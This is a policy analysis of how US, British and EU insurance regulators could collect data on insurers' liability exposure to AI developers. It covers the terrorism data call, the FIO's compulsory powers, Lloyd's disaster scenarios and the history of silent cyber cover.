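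Two less prominent items come closer to measuring potential losses. Insurers must report the largest net amount they have insured on any single risk, excluding workers' compensation. They must also describe how they estimate their probable maximum loss and where that exposure is concentrated. In the example, each insurer keeps $28 million of the developer's risk, but a big insurer will have a larger risk, perhaps a refinery, and would report that figure instead. When describing their probable maximum loss, insurers mainly discuss hurricanes and earthquakes, for which they have models.

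Large insurers also send regulators a confidential annual assessment of their own risks and capital, known as an ORSA, in which they could discuss AI if they thought it material. California's new Long-Term Solvency Planning Regulation goes further by requiring insurers to assess how AI, cyber threats, climate change and other challenges could affect their finances over the coming decades, with heavier duties for those that write more than $50 million in premiums nationwide, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). Insurers must consider their underwriting as well as their operations and investments, and tell the state how they are analysing and preparing for the risks.

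The California rule may prompt some insurers to examine silent cover for the first time, which would be useful. But a description of how a company prepares for AI does not give a figure for what it could owe, and prose answers are hard to add up across a market.

### A reporting category for AI

The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which the NAIC has spent much of 2026 working on, does not fill this gap because it covers insurers' own use of AI in tasks such as pricing and handling claims. Examiners can choose among four exhibits, which cover how much AI the insurer uses, how it governs that use, its high-risk models and the data behind them. An insurer that had promised an AI developer $70 million but used no AI itself would have nothing to report.

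Twelve states began testing the supplement in March 2026, using it in examinations of property, life and health insurers, according to Mondaq. After several rounds of comments, the working group released version 7.0 and planned to present it for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of 14–17 November, according to The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026). The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI, which roughly half the states have adopted, also focuses on insurers' own systems. The work at least shows that state regulators can agree on detailed questions about AI and test them on companies within a year.

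A better precedent is the NAIC's cyber insurance supplement. Cyber cover used to be hidden in the accounts, as AI cover is now, because insurers reported it under broad lines such as other liability. Starting with their 2015 business, insurers have had to file a separate supplement showing the number of cyber policies and claims, the premiums and the losses. They report standalone cyber policies separately from cyber cover sold as part of a package. Regulators and the public could then see how large the market was, which insurers dominated it and whether it was profitable. Insurers filed the first figures almost two decades after they began selling cyber policies.

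Similarly, Trout and colleagues propose that regulators encourage or require insurers to report market-level data on AI cover to the NAIC in the United States and to the Council of Lloyd's, which governs the Lloyd's insurance market in London. They suggest reporting the number of policies in force, direct premiums written, and loss ratios, meaning the share of premiums that goes to pay claims.

These statistics would be cheap to collect and would settle some basic disputes, such as whether affirmative AI cover is growing fast enough to replace what the exclusions remove. But they would be a poor measure of catastrophe exposure. The $700 million layer would appear in the tables as ten policies with $14 million in premiums, the same total as 14,000 small firms paying $1,000 each for an AI endorsement. The loss ratio would be misleading, because it would be 0% in every year before the disaster,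 which looks like a healthy market, and 5,000% in the year of the disaster.

It would help a great deal if insurers also reported the total of their limits in force, split between companies that develop AI models and companies that use them. A regulator could then see that insurers had promised developers up to $700 million, but still could not tell which policies a single event would trigger.

Silent AI cover would be harder to report, because an insurer charges no separate premium for a risk that its policy never mentions. Any table of AI premiums would therefore omit the largest part of the exposure. Premiums for express AI cover can also be hard to separate. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS, and it would presumably have to estimate how much of each premium was for AI, as insurers have had to do for cyber cover sold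 in packages. Trout and colleagues also suggest that the British regulator and Lloyd's set a date by which insurers must end silent AI cover. If US states did the same, insurers would have to either exclude AI losses or cover them expressly, and the statistics would become more complete as policies were renewed.

Insurers file annual supplements after the year ends. If the NAIC adopted an AI supplement during 2027, the first figures would probably arrive in the spring of 2028. A state that wanted them sooner would have to order its insurers to produce them.

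## Compulsory requests for data in the United States

US regulators can order insurers to answer questions that go beyond their routine filings. Each state can examine the insurers it licenses. States can also send the same questions to a whole market at once, which is known as a data call. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office (FIO) can demand data from insurers across the country, although it does not regulate them. Officials have used these powers to study terrorism insurance and the effect of climate risk on home insurance, but apparently not to study AI liability.

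### State examinations and data calls

Most state examination laws follow an NAIC model that requires the commissioner to examine each licensed insurer at least once every five years and allows extra examinations at any time. Examiners can inspect an insurer's records, issue subpoenas and question people under oath. An insurer that refuses can lose its licence.

An examination suits a regulator who already suspects that a particular insurer has covered an AI developer. The examiner could ask for the policy, the developer's application, the reinsurance contracts and the insurer's own estimate of its worst loss. In the earlier example, these documents would show that one insurer owes $70 million and keeps $28 million of that after reinsurance. Regulators would have to examine all ten insurers to learn the same about the whole $700 million layer. States usually leave an examination to the insurer's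 home state, so this could involve ten states.

A data call gathers less about each company but reaches many more of them. In August 2025 Alabama's commissioner sent one to every company writing private car, commercial car, medical professional or other professional liability insurance in the state. The Alabama Department of Insurance's *ALDOI Releases Liability Insurance Coverage Data Call* (2026) announced the resulting report five months later, so a single state can collect liability data fairly quickly. But the call left out general liability, the main target of the standard AI exclusions.

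States question insurers nationally through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which can't compel anyone to answer. *Shell Game*, an article in the insurance trade magazine Rough Notes, points out that the NAIC has to rely on the authority of one or more states. In practice, a few states can reach most of the largest insurers, because those insurers hold licences almost everywhere.

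The twelve states that tested the NAIC's AI supplement in 2026 also relied on their examination powers, mainly to keep the answers confidential. Each state could decide whether to make participation compulsory, according to Mondaq's *What To Do If You Receive An NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. The supplement covers only insurers' own use of AI, but a state could use the same powers to ask what its insurers might owe for other companies' AI.

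### How FIO can compel an answer

Congress created the Federal Insurance Office (FIO) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to monitor the insurance industry. Section 313 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code sets out FIO's powers, which cover all insurance except health, crop and most long-term care policies. Getting data from an unwilling insurer takes up to five steps.

1. FIO can ask for the data, and insurers can provide it voluntarily.
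2. Before compelling anyone, FIO must check with the relevant federal agencies and state regulators, and look at public sources. If it can get the data from them in good time, it has to.
3. If it can't, it may order an insurer, or an insurer's affiliate, to submit whatever it reasonably needs for its work.
4. If the company refuses, FIO's director can issue a subpoena, after finding in writing that FIO needs the data and has done the check in step 2.
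5. If the company ignores the subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt.

The third step can take months, because FIO must also comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act. That law generally applies when a federal agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency must publish the proposed questions twice for comment and get approval from the White House budget office. FIO could therefore move much faster if it asked nine or fewer insurers about one developer's tower, rather than the ten in the example.

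FIO's duties are broad enough to justify asking about AI. They include monitoring "all aspects of the insurance industry" and identifying gaps in regulation that could contribute to a systemic crisis.

FIO is more limited in whom it can ask. For compulsory requests, an insurer is any entity that "writes insurance or reinsures risks" and "issues contracts or policies in 1 or more States". This includes reinsurers, captives and surplus lines insurers, if they issue contracts in a state. The definition excludes brokers, who often know better than anyone which insurers have joined a tower. It also excludes investors in catastrophe bonds, who lose their money if a defined disaster occurs, and technology companies that promise in an ordinary commercial contract to cover a partner's losses. FIO probably can't compel data from an offshore reinsurer that issues all its contracts abroad either. In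 the example, the company carrying $150 million of the captive's risk could be such a reinsurer.

An AI developer isn't an insurer either, but FIO might be able to question one that owns a captive. The statute defines an affiliate as any person who controls an insurer, is controlled by one, or shares a controlling owner with one. A developer that owned a captive licensed in Vermont would control an insurer. On a plain reading, FIO could order the developer itself to describe its retention and its whole tower, including layers that don't involve its captive. This reading seems to be untested, and it wouldn't apply to a developer without a captive.

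The Office of Financial Research (OFR), also part of the Treasury, has a similar power. It can require reports from financial companies, including insurers, and enforce the requirement with a subpoena, but only to assess threats to the country's financial stability. One developer's $700 million layer would not pose such a threat, though losses on thousands of silent policies might.

From the start, the Federal Insurance Office (FIO) has been cautious about compelling insurers to provide data. Its first director, Michael McRaith, assured insurance executives in January 2012 that it was not a regulatory authority and had to try public sources first, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2012). FIO is not known to have issued a subpoena, although it could have done so without publicity.

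### The terrorism insurance data call

FIO's main regular data collection has a separate legal basis, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most commercial policies. In return, the Treasury pays part of the insured losses from any attack it certifies as terrorism. Congress did not add the duty to collect data every year until 2015. The 2016 round was voluntary, and the ten since then have been compulsory.

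Representative Mike Flood, the programme's House sponsor, noted in Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026) that it has never had a claim. All of the data therefore concern promises to pay for disasters that have not happened, and a government would want the same kind of data about AI.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) gave insurers until 15 May to report on their 2025 business. The states use the same four templates, so an insurer can send mostly the same answers to both levels of government. The Federal Insurance Office published the results in June in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

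| Template | Who fills it in | Share of premiums | Estimated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small insurers | US groups with at least $1 billion in relevant premiums or in surplus (assets minus liabilities) | 78% | At least 99.7% |
| Small insurers | US groups below both thresholds, unless their relevant premiums are under $10 million | 11% | At least 74.1% |
| Foreign surplus lines insurers | Those on an NAIC list that don't belong to a group already reporting | 6% | 85–95% |
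| Captives | Those licensed in a state that provide terrorism cover | 5% | A "significant majority" |

The response rate for captives is uncertain because most captives publish no accounts to check it against. The Treasury asks state regulators and brokers whether the number reporting looks right. In 2026, 647 captives reported, about 19% of the 3,466 in an industry count of US captives. The Centers for Better Insurance, which commented on the programme, thinks captives underreport. The Treasury disagrees, because most of the captives that did not report wrote no terrorism cover and so had nothing to report. Captives based abroad are outside the programme unless they have a state licence or qualify as surplus lines insurers, and only two took part.

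The programme also excludes reinsurance, so the Treasury learns about it only from the insurers that buy it. A similar AI data call would cover the $420 million that the ten insurers in the example passed to reinsurers, but not the $105 million of retrocession.

Even so, the compulsory figures changed the government's view of the market. In 2014 a presidential working group put the reinsurance available for terrorism at $6 billion to $8 billion. For 2022, insurers other than captives reported having $74.6 billion of reinsurance for a single terrorism loss. The market grew between those years, and the two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing, but an official who relied on the older estimate could have been wrong by a factor of nine. Insurers also reported far less reinsurance for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, for which a backstop matters most.

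### Testing an attack on data centres

The most useful part of the data call for AI is an annual scenario in which the Treasury describes an attack and asks insurers what they would owe on the policies they have in force. The 2026 scenario was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, which also disrupted the cloud services that run on them. Insurers estimated their losses at about $14.6 billion, of which roughly $12.9 billion came from cyber cover.

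| Who would pay ($bn) | Non-small insurers | Foreign surplus lines insurers | Captives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurers themselves | 1.68 | 2.97 | 0.98 | 5.63 |
| Private reinsurers | 1.45 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 4.10 |
| The Treasury | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 4.85 |
| Total | 4.23 | 5.63 | 4.72 | 14.58 |

Captives collect 5% of the premiums but would face about a third of these losses and receive nearly half of the Treasury's money. They would receive so much because an insurer has to bear losses equal to 20% of its premiums before the Treasury pays anything, and captives have small premiums. Nobody could have worked out these shares from premiums alone. The Treasury would later recover its $4.85 billion plus 40% through a surcharge on commercial policyholders.

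The Ashburn question would help much less with an AI developer's liability. The Treasury has left liability policies out of the scenario in every year except 2020, because it is hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack by a third party. Estimating an AI developer's liability depends mostly on that prediction. Small insurers don't have to answer the scenario question.

The Treasury doesn't see most of insurers' individual answers. By law, an outside company collects the data and passes them on in aggregated or anonymised form. That company is the Insurance Services Office, which also drafts the standard AI exclusions. This protects insurers' secrets and works for a programme that mainly needs national totals. It would be a serious drawback for AI, because if ten anonymous insurers each reported $70 million of cover for AI developers, the Treasury couldn't tell whether they had insured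 the same developer or ten different ones.

FIO has partly solved this problem for cyber insurance. In the 2025 data call, 147 insurers reported 3.7 million cyber policies with combined limits of $1.94 trillion and $4.79 billion in premiums. Unlike the annual accounts, these figures show how much insurers have promised to pay as well as how much they have earned. FIO then built artificial portfolios resembling those of 61 insurers and ran them through a commercial model of cyberattacks, simulating three kinds of attack 10,000 times. It left out policy exclusions and reinsurance. A model of AI losses would be of little use if it left out exclusions, because they determine whether insurers owe anything.

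### The dispute over home insurance data

FIO had a harder time when it tried to start a new data collection under its own powers. In October 2022 it proposed to collect data by ZIP code from hundreds of home insurers to find out how climate risk was affecting the price and availability of cover. FIO said no regulator held consistent data at that level of detail for the whole country.

Insurers and state regulators objected. NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, argued that FIO was supposed to use public data where it could and then work with the states, and accused it of treating its last resort as a first option. In March 2024 the two sides agreed on a joint collection, in which insurers would send their data to the NAIC under state authority and the NAIC would give FIO an anonymised portion. The request went to more than 400 insurers that together held over 80% of the market.

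Not every state participated. When members of Congress asked which ones had declined, the NAIC replied that insurers, not states, were submitting the data, and that it had never needed every state to participate. Rough Notes considered this evasive. The answer is partly fair, because a national insurer can report on its business in a state that didn't participate. But an insurer that operates only in that state could avoid the request.

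The Treasury published the results in January 2025, using data from more than 330 insurers. Between 2018 and 2022, average premiums rose 8.7% faster than inflation. Homeowners in the riskiest fifth of ZIP codes paid 82% more than those in the safest fifth, and insurers were much more likely to refuse to renew their policies. These were the most detailed national figures anyone had produced, but they came out 27 months after FIO's proposal and stopped at 2022.

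The Pinpoint Policy Institute, which opposes FIO's subpoena power, describes the episode as FIO backing down. FIO did give up its own compulsory request, and with it control over the questions and access to each insurer's answers, but it got the national data it wanted without a subpoena. The states might well not have collected data on this scale if FIO had not been about to do so.

### Whether FIO should keep its powers

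The dispute also led Representative Scott Fitzgerald to introduce the Insurance Data Protection Act in September 2023. The bill would take away FIO's subpoena power and limit how it collects data, according to S&P Global. The House Financial Services Committee approved a version that also covered OFR in April 2024, as CollisionWeek's *U.S. House Financial Services Committee Advances Bill to Limit Federal Insurance Office* (2024) reported. The bill did not become law, and Fitzgerald reintroduced it in May 2025. Representative Ben Cline has pushed to abolish FIO, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for the Federal Insurance Office?*. Neither proposal appears to have passed since, and FIO was still operating in June 2026, when it published the terrorism report.

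State regulators want to abolish the Federal Insurance Office (FIO) in its present form. *Eliminate the Federal Insurance Office* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), argues that Congress left insurance regulation to the states, and that FIO's subpoena and data powers duplicate those of state regulators and undermine their independence. The NAIC would let the Treasury keep insurance experts for tasks such as the terrorism programme. Flood would keep FIO, but mainly to represent American insurers' interests in Europe.

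The complaint about duplication is reasonable when states already hold the data, but it is weaker for AI liability, because no regulator seems to have collected any. The law already allows FIO to compel insurers to provide data only when it can't get the data from a state in good time. States can respond that they are able to collect the missing data themselves. The home insurance collection suggests that they can, but it also shows that some states will decline and that the NAIC can't force them to take part.

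If Congress removed FIO's subpoena power, FIO could still request data, but insurers could refuse without facing a court order. The terrorism data call would continue even if Congress abolished FIO, because the Treasury secretary has the duty to carry it out.

### A federal backstop for AI

More ambitiously, the federal government could make reporting a condition of its help. Several groups want it to share the cost of an AI catastrophe, and any such programme could include its own data call.

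CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each nuclear operator carries private insurance, the whole industry pays into a second layer after an accident, and the federal government backs both layers. Trout and colleagues have outlined an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

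In the earlier example, private cover would pay the first $500 million of the $5 billion and the pool would pay the other $4.5 billion. The government would pay nothing. If ten AI developers shared the pool equally, each would owe $450 million, including the nine that had not caused the accident. The pool would depend on their ability to pay, so the government would need financial reports from developers as well as insurers. Those reports would give it information about developers that insurance regulators lack.

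The terrorism programme is the obvious alternative model, and it would require different data. Suppose one of the ten insurers collects $2 billion a year in eligible premiums. It would have to bear the first $400 million of losses, so it would get no federal money for its $70 million share of the developer's tower. But if it also owed $1 billion to the developer's customers, its losses would total $1.07 billion, and the Treasury would pay 80% of the amount above $400 million, or $536 million. The cost to the public would depend far more on the insurer's other policies than on the developer's tower.

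The existing programme would pay for few AI disasters. The Treasury can certify an attack only if people carried it out to coerce the public or influence the government. A blackout caused by a faulty AI agent would not qualify, though an attack by terrorists who used AI might. Even then, insurers can apply their usual exclusions to terrorism cover, so a policy that excludes AI losses would probably exclude those caused by a certified attack too.

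Experts disagree about whether AI needs a backstop. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom CSIS quotes, expect worries about insuring AI to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They think a private market will develop, as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That understates the backstop's risks, because a promise of federal money can change behaviour before anyone claims it. Trout and colleagues themselves warn that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy and has encouraged risk-taking.

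The debate over cyber insurance shows how the sides are likely to divide over AI. FDD (2026), a comment by the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls for a separate federal cyber reinsurance programme with a cap on total liability and a way to recover taxpayers' money. The NAIC told the Treasury that the cyber market was still developing and did not show the kind of shortage that followed September 2001, according to comments quoted by the Federal Insurance Office. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which represents insurers, accepted that large cyber events remain hard to model and insure, but said that mainly private insurers were dealing with them. The NAIC and the association could make the same case about AI.

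The size of the backstop would also be a guess at present. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage. That is several times what their proposed pool would hold, and the government would presumably face much of the difference. CSIS wants better data on AI incidents before Congress commits money, and a precise legal definition of the event that triggers payment. It would be sensible to collect exposure data in the same period, instead of waiting thirteen years as Congress did with terrorism.

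No backstop seems imminent. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, written in autumn 2026, found that competing AI bills in Congress were unlikely to advance soon and that liability for advanced AI remained unresolved.

### What an AI liability data call could look like

No US regulator is known to have issued or formally proposed a data call on insurers' liability for AI. The closest proposal comes from CSIS, which wants the NAIC to convene state and federal officials to map AI exclusions nationally. CSIS also wants insurers to declare by a set deadline, for each line of business, whether they cover AI expressly, cover it silently or exclude it.

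CSIS expects the map to cost little, because officials could compile it from filings that states have already approved. But someone would still have to ask insurers which policies contain the exclusions.

A first data call could begin with facts that insurers already have in their records:

- the limits they have sold to companies that develop AI models, before and after reinsurance, with each developer's name;
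- the number of policies that include each AI exclusion, by form number, and the combined limits of those that include none.

A regulator can't reconstruct a tower without the names. Regulators would also have to ask about several kinds of insurance at once, because a data call on general liability alone could miss most of the losses from a large event. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of incidents, lawsuits and insurers' filings, identifies five ways AI losses could build up across different lines.

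Asking about silent cover would be harder, and the first answers would be rough estimates. Regulators could still learn something from which insurers could not answer.

California would be a natural state to start with, because its confidential tax reports could show which surplus lines insurers cover OpenAI and Anthropic. It could question the insurers it licenses and ask other states to question the rest. If a state moved as fast as Alabama did, a request in January 2027 could produce a report by that summer, well before any new annual supplement produced its first figures. A national request through the NAIC might take closer to a year, judging by the home insurance collection.

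The Treasury could collect data more quickly through its annual terrorism insurance data call than through a new FIO request. The terrorism law's list of what the call should cover ends with "such other matters as the Secretary considers appropriate". The Treasury already uses the call to ask detailed questions about cyber insurance. It could add a few about AI developers, as long as they helped it judge how the programme would respond to an attack. It would need approval for the new form. The answers would also leave out professional liability insurance, which the programme doesn't cover but which may include some of a developer's most important policies.

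This route depends on Congress extending the programme, which is due to expire on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it through 2034, and a Senate bill with 23 sponsors would do the same.

The scenario would be the hardest part of the request to write. It would have to specify which model failed, how many of its users suffered losses, and whether courts held the developer, the users or both responsible, so that insurers' answers were comparable. The Treasury has left liability out of six years of terrorism scenarios since 2020 because it considered liability too uncertain to ask about.

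## Exposure returns and scenario tests in Britain and Europe

British supervisors rely heavily on scenarios like the Treasury's. They ask every insurer what the same imagined disaster would cost it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, does this every few years, and Lloyd's of London does it twice a year.

Lloyd's is a marketplace of dozens of separate syndicates. Investors put up the capital, managing agents run the syndicates, and several syndicates usually share a large policy. A central body sets the market's rules and reports to the PRA on its behalf. Together, Lloyd's syndicates sell more US surplus lines insurance than any single insurer, so London may well hold records of a Californian developer's policy that no US state has on file. From here on, suppose the ten insurers in the example are all Lloyd's syndicates.

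### What one event would cost a syndicate

Lloyd's Realistic Disaster Scenarios are imagined events, including natural catastrophes, cyberattacks and a collision between aircraft. In 2026 syndicates had to estimate their losses from these events twice, for policies in force on 1 January and for those in force on 1 July, according to Lloyd's *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*.

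A syndicate does the sum policy by policy. Each layer of a tower pays

min(limit, max(0, loss − attachment point)),

where the attachment point is the size of loss at which the layer starts to pay. In the example, the captive's layer attaches at $100 million and has a limit of $200 million. The ten syndicates' layer attaches at $300 million and has a limit of $700 million.

| Damages ($m) | Developer's retention | Captive | Ten syndicates | Developer, above the tower |
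|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 700 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 200 | 700 | 4,000 |

Once damages reach $1 billion, the syndicates owe $700 million, and that amount doesn't grow if damages rise further. This cap partly answers the US Treasury's reason for leaving liability out of its terrorism exercise, which is that liability is too unpredictable for a scenario. A supervisor can find the most this tower could pay by using any event that clearly causes more than $1 billion in damages, and can tell syndicates to assume that the developer is liable. The syndicates would still have to decide whether their policies cover the event.

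Lloyd's already includes liability in one scenario, the aircraft collision. It used to cap the liability losses that syndicates could assume in that scenario, but it has removed the caps and now lets syndicates use their own methods. The change probably makes each estimate more realistic, but it makes the estimates harder to compare. Aviation insurers can at least draw on decades of judgments and settlements, which AI insurers don't have.

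Lloyd's also limits a syndicate's loss from any one scenario. The loss before reinsurance should not exceed 80% of the syndicate's required capital and expected profit combined, and the loss after reinsurance should not exceed 30%. For a syndicate whose capital and profit total $500 million, the limits are $400 million before reinsurance and $150 million after. Its share of the developer's tower, $70 million before reinsurance and $28 million after, is far below both.

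If the same syndicate also owes the $1 billion to the developer's customers, its gross loss is $1.07 billion, more than two and a half times the gross ceiling. If it has passed on 60% of that loss, its net loss is $428 million, nearly three times the net ceiling. A syndicate that expects to break a guideline has to tell Lloyd's in advance, so Lloyd's would learn of the breach before a disaster, but only if someone had set a scenario in which one AI model fails for all its users.

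The ceilings don't apply to two "Alternative" scenarios, which syndicates choose themselves. A syndicate worried about AI could use one to report a hypothetical AI disaster, but Lloyd's could not add up the answers because each syndicate would have imagined a different event.

### Whether the returns would find the developer's policy

Lloyd's does not mention AI in its description of the 2026 returns. It sends out the detailed templates separately, so one of them could still include a question about AI. Even without such a question, some of the returns could include an AI developer's policy.

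| Return | What syndicates report | What it could show of the developer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Disaster Scenarios | Gross and net loss from each set event | Its cost, if a set event triggers it |
| Cyber aggregates | Total cyber exposure on 1 January | Its limit, within a total, if the syndicate treats it as cyber |
| Non-natural catastrophe return | Gross man-made catastrophe loss at the 1-in-200 level | A part of one figure, if the syndicate has modelled it |
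| Reinsurance structure return | Reinsurance contracts in force, with retentions and limits | The reinsurance that protects it |
| Top-twenty return | The market's largest net exposures in each class of business | The policy itself, if it is large enough after reinsurance |

The top-twenty return is the most promising. Lloyd's collects it for the PRA and for regulators in Belgium and Canada. Syndicates that share a policy report it under a common reference number, and for Canada, Lloyd's adds up the amounts reported under each number to find the largest policies. If it did the same in the example, it would combine ten entries of $28 million into a single net exposure of $280 million, which no single syndicate's return would show.

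But the ranking uses net exposure, so reinsurance can push a policy off the list. If the ten syndicates had reinsured 95% of the risk instead of 60%, they would keep only $35 million between them, and the policy would probably drop out of the top twenty even though they would still owe the developer $700 million. Policies with the $50 million limits that insurers now offer for AI would be even less likely to make the list.

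Lloyd's first asked for the non-natural catastrophe return during planning for 2026. From 2027, it plans to replace measures based on premiums with a new approach based on the returns. This is an improvement for AI, because premiums are a poor guide to potential losses. In the return, each syndicate reports its 1-in-200 loss, the amount it estimates it has a 0.5% chance of exceeding in a year. That figure depends on how likely the syndicate thinks an AI catastrophe is. If it puts the chance at 1 in 500, the $70 million may hardly affect the figure. A scenario avoids this problem because the syndicate has to assume that the event has happened.

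The best model for an AI return may be the Lloyd's return on war and on nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological losses. Syndicates must report their total exposure by region, including exposure from policies that cover these risks only incidentally, so Lloyd's already makes insurers count a kind of silent cover. If an AI system helped someone release a pathogen, some of the policies that would pay may already be in these totals, though they would not be identified as AI exposure. Lloyd's also collects data separately on nuclear liability, which resembles AI developers' liability in having few policyholders and enormous possible losses.

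An easier option is to label the policies. Managing agents must give every policy at least one risk code, and in July 2026 Lloyd's announced six new codes for 2027 in *Risk Codes Guidance and Mapping Notes* (2026). One covers physical damage to computing hardware, including machines that train or run large language models. None is for AI liability, so the new codes will help Lloyd's identify some of the insurance on AI developers' chips but not their liability insurance for what their models do.

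Lloyd's says it changes the codes only when it considers a change essential for oversight or when the market broadly agrees on a request. Some codes are very specific. Another of the new ones is for nuclear liability with a limitation period of more than 30 years, and a code for companies that develop AI models would be no narrower. Such a code would not help identify silent cover, because an underwriter who hasn't thought about AI won't use it.

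Lloyd's can fine managing agents for late, incomplete or inaccurate returns, so it has some way to get honest answers to any question it adds to the returns.

### How Britain dealt with silent cyber cover

Silent cover caused the same problem with cyber risk a decade ago. A property policy written with only faulty wiring in mind might have to pay for a factory fire started by a computer virus.

The PRA surveyed insurers, brokers and modelling firms between October 2015 and June 2016. It concluded that silent cyber exposure was material and that most insurers had no robust way to measure or manage it. In supervisory statement SS4/17, published in July 2017, the PRA said it expected insurers to identify and manage the exposure, for example by charging for it, excluding it or limiting it. It also expected boards to agree how much cyber risk to accept, and insurers to run stress tests that considered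 how losses could build up across different products or through a shared cloud provider.

The PRA then ran a follow-up survey and reported the results in January 2019. Most insurers accepted that several traditional kinds of insurance had considerable silent exposure, but they disagreed widely about how much. For property, marine and aviation business, their estimates ranged from minimal to the full policy limits. The PRA asked insurers to draw up plans to reduce their silent exposure.

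Such a wide range makes a market total nearly meaningless, but the finding was useful because it showed that insurers were interpreting similar wording in incompatible ways and that the PRA could not rely on their figures when assessing capital.

In July 2019 Lloyd's Market Bulletin Y5258 required underwriters to state in every policy whether it covered or excluded losses from a cyber event, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog. The rule first applied to insurance of the policyholder's own property, and later phases extended it to liability insurance and treaty reinsurance. The last phase took effect in 2021, about six years after the PRA began its first survey.

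There is some evidence that this worked. In 2022 the PRA asked 17 general insurers and 21 Lloyd's syndicates to estimate their losses from a cloud outage, a mass data theft and a wave of ransomware. The Bank of England published the findings in January 2023. The share of claims from silent cover had fallen significantly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Regulator Stress Test Highlights Cyber Insurance Concerns*.

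Insurers can reduce their share of silent claims without owing less. An insurer could comply with the order by covering cyber losses in every policy, which would eliminate its silent exposure but leave its total exposure as high as before. Where insurers chose exclusions, nobody could be sure they would hold. The same test found that insurers varied widely in their ability to estimate what they would owe if key exclusions failed. They also disagreed about how likely each scenario was, and different models gave them different loss estimates.

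The campaign also produced no list of who had insured whom. It made policies easier to read, which helps in working out whether they cover a given loss, but a government that wanted to know the amounts insured still had to ask for them.

### Who should end silent AI cover

Lloyd's has so far preferred to persuade the market on AI rather than dictate policy wording. Rachel Turk, its chief of performance and strategy, told the market in May 2026 that it was often unclear whether underwriters meant their cyber policies to cover liability, and that AI was adding to the uncertainty. She acknowledged that Lloyd's had a mixed record when it dictated wording, and urged the market to regulate itself through greater consistency and transparency (Wells, 2026, *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*). She was speaking mainly about cyber insurance, so her remarks are only a sign of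 how Lloyd's would treat AI in other policies, not a settled position.

Lloyd's still dictates some policy wording. Under its July bulletin on risk codes, some cyber war exclusions remain subject to existing rules, and underwriters can't use a new code to avoid those rules. War is the cyber risk most likely to hit many policies at once. A defect in a widely used AI model could also hit many at once, so there is a reasonable case for treating the two alike.

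The market has begun the work Turk asked for. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the managing agents, has published *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a set of slides by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The slides examine an "absolute" AI exclusion broad enough to remove cover for what a company says about its use of AI. The association also surveyed underwriters in mid-2025 and got 144 responses. According to its *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), respondents thought the scenario with the greatest potential impact was a professional, such as an adviser, whose AI tool makes a costly mistake. The other scenarios were a computer failure, a product recall and an accident involving a self-driving vehicle.

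The survey collected opinions, not policy limits or the number of policies, and its summary describes no claim against a model developer. Its respondents may also be too confident in how their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed this risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

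Trout and colleagues want the PRA or Lloyd's to issue a notice setting their proposed deadline for ending silent AI cover. Their argument rests largely on how much silent cover there is. An estimate they cite suggests that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, which would make silent cover more than nine times as large as affirmative cover. But nobody has published a reliable figure for either, so the percentage can't be converted into dollars. PYMNTS notes that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, and the company that produced the estimate does sell AI insurance.

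Other evidence suggests that the exposure is real. In research by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow. This figure is also a share of the people surveyed and doesn't measure how much money was lost.

A notice would be harder to write for AI than for cyber. Trout and colleagues point out that the standard US exclusions define generative AI so broadly that they put a simple chatbot in the same category as an agent that acts on its own for days. AI is also becoming part of ordinary software, so an insurer may struggle to say which losses "arise from" AI when an engineer, an AI agent and a conventional program all contributed to the same design.

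Insurers could also respond to a deadline by excluding AI from all their policies. The government would then know much more about who would pay, since it would be the developer and its customers, but victims might be worse off. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions reduce uncertainty but worry that an insurer that excludes AI leaves the market and stops learning about the risk.

Even so, a deadline looks better than waiting for the market to agree. Lloyd's tried gentler methods with cyber for years before its 2019 order. Underwriters have little reason to raise the subject with a customer who might go to a competitor. A government would get more from the notice if it then issued a data call on the results.

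### The European Union's forms

The EU has added cyber to its standard insurance returns, which goes further than Britain did in 2019. Since the end of 2023, insurers with more than a small amount of cyber business have had to file an annual template, S.14.03, with their national supervisors. The template lists each insurer's cyber products, with figures that include premiums, claims and sums insured.

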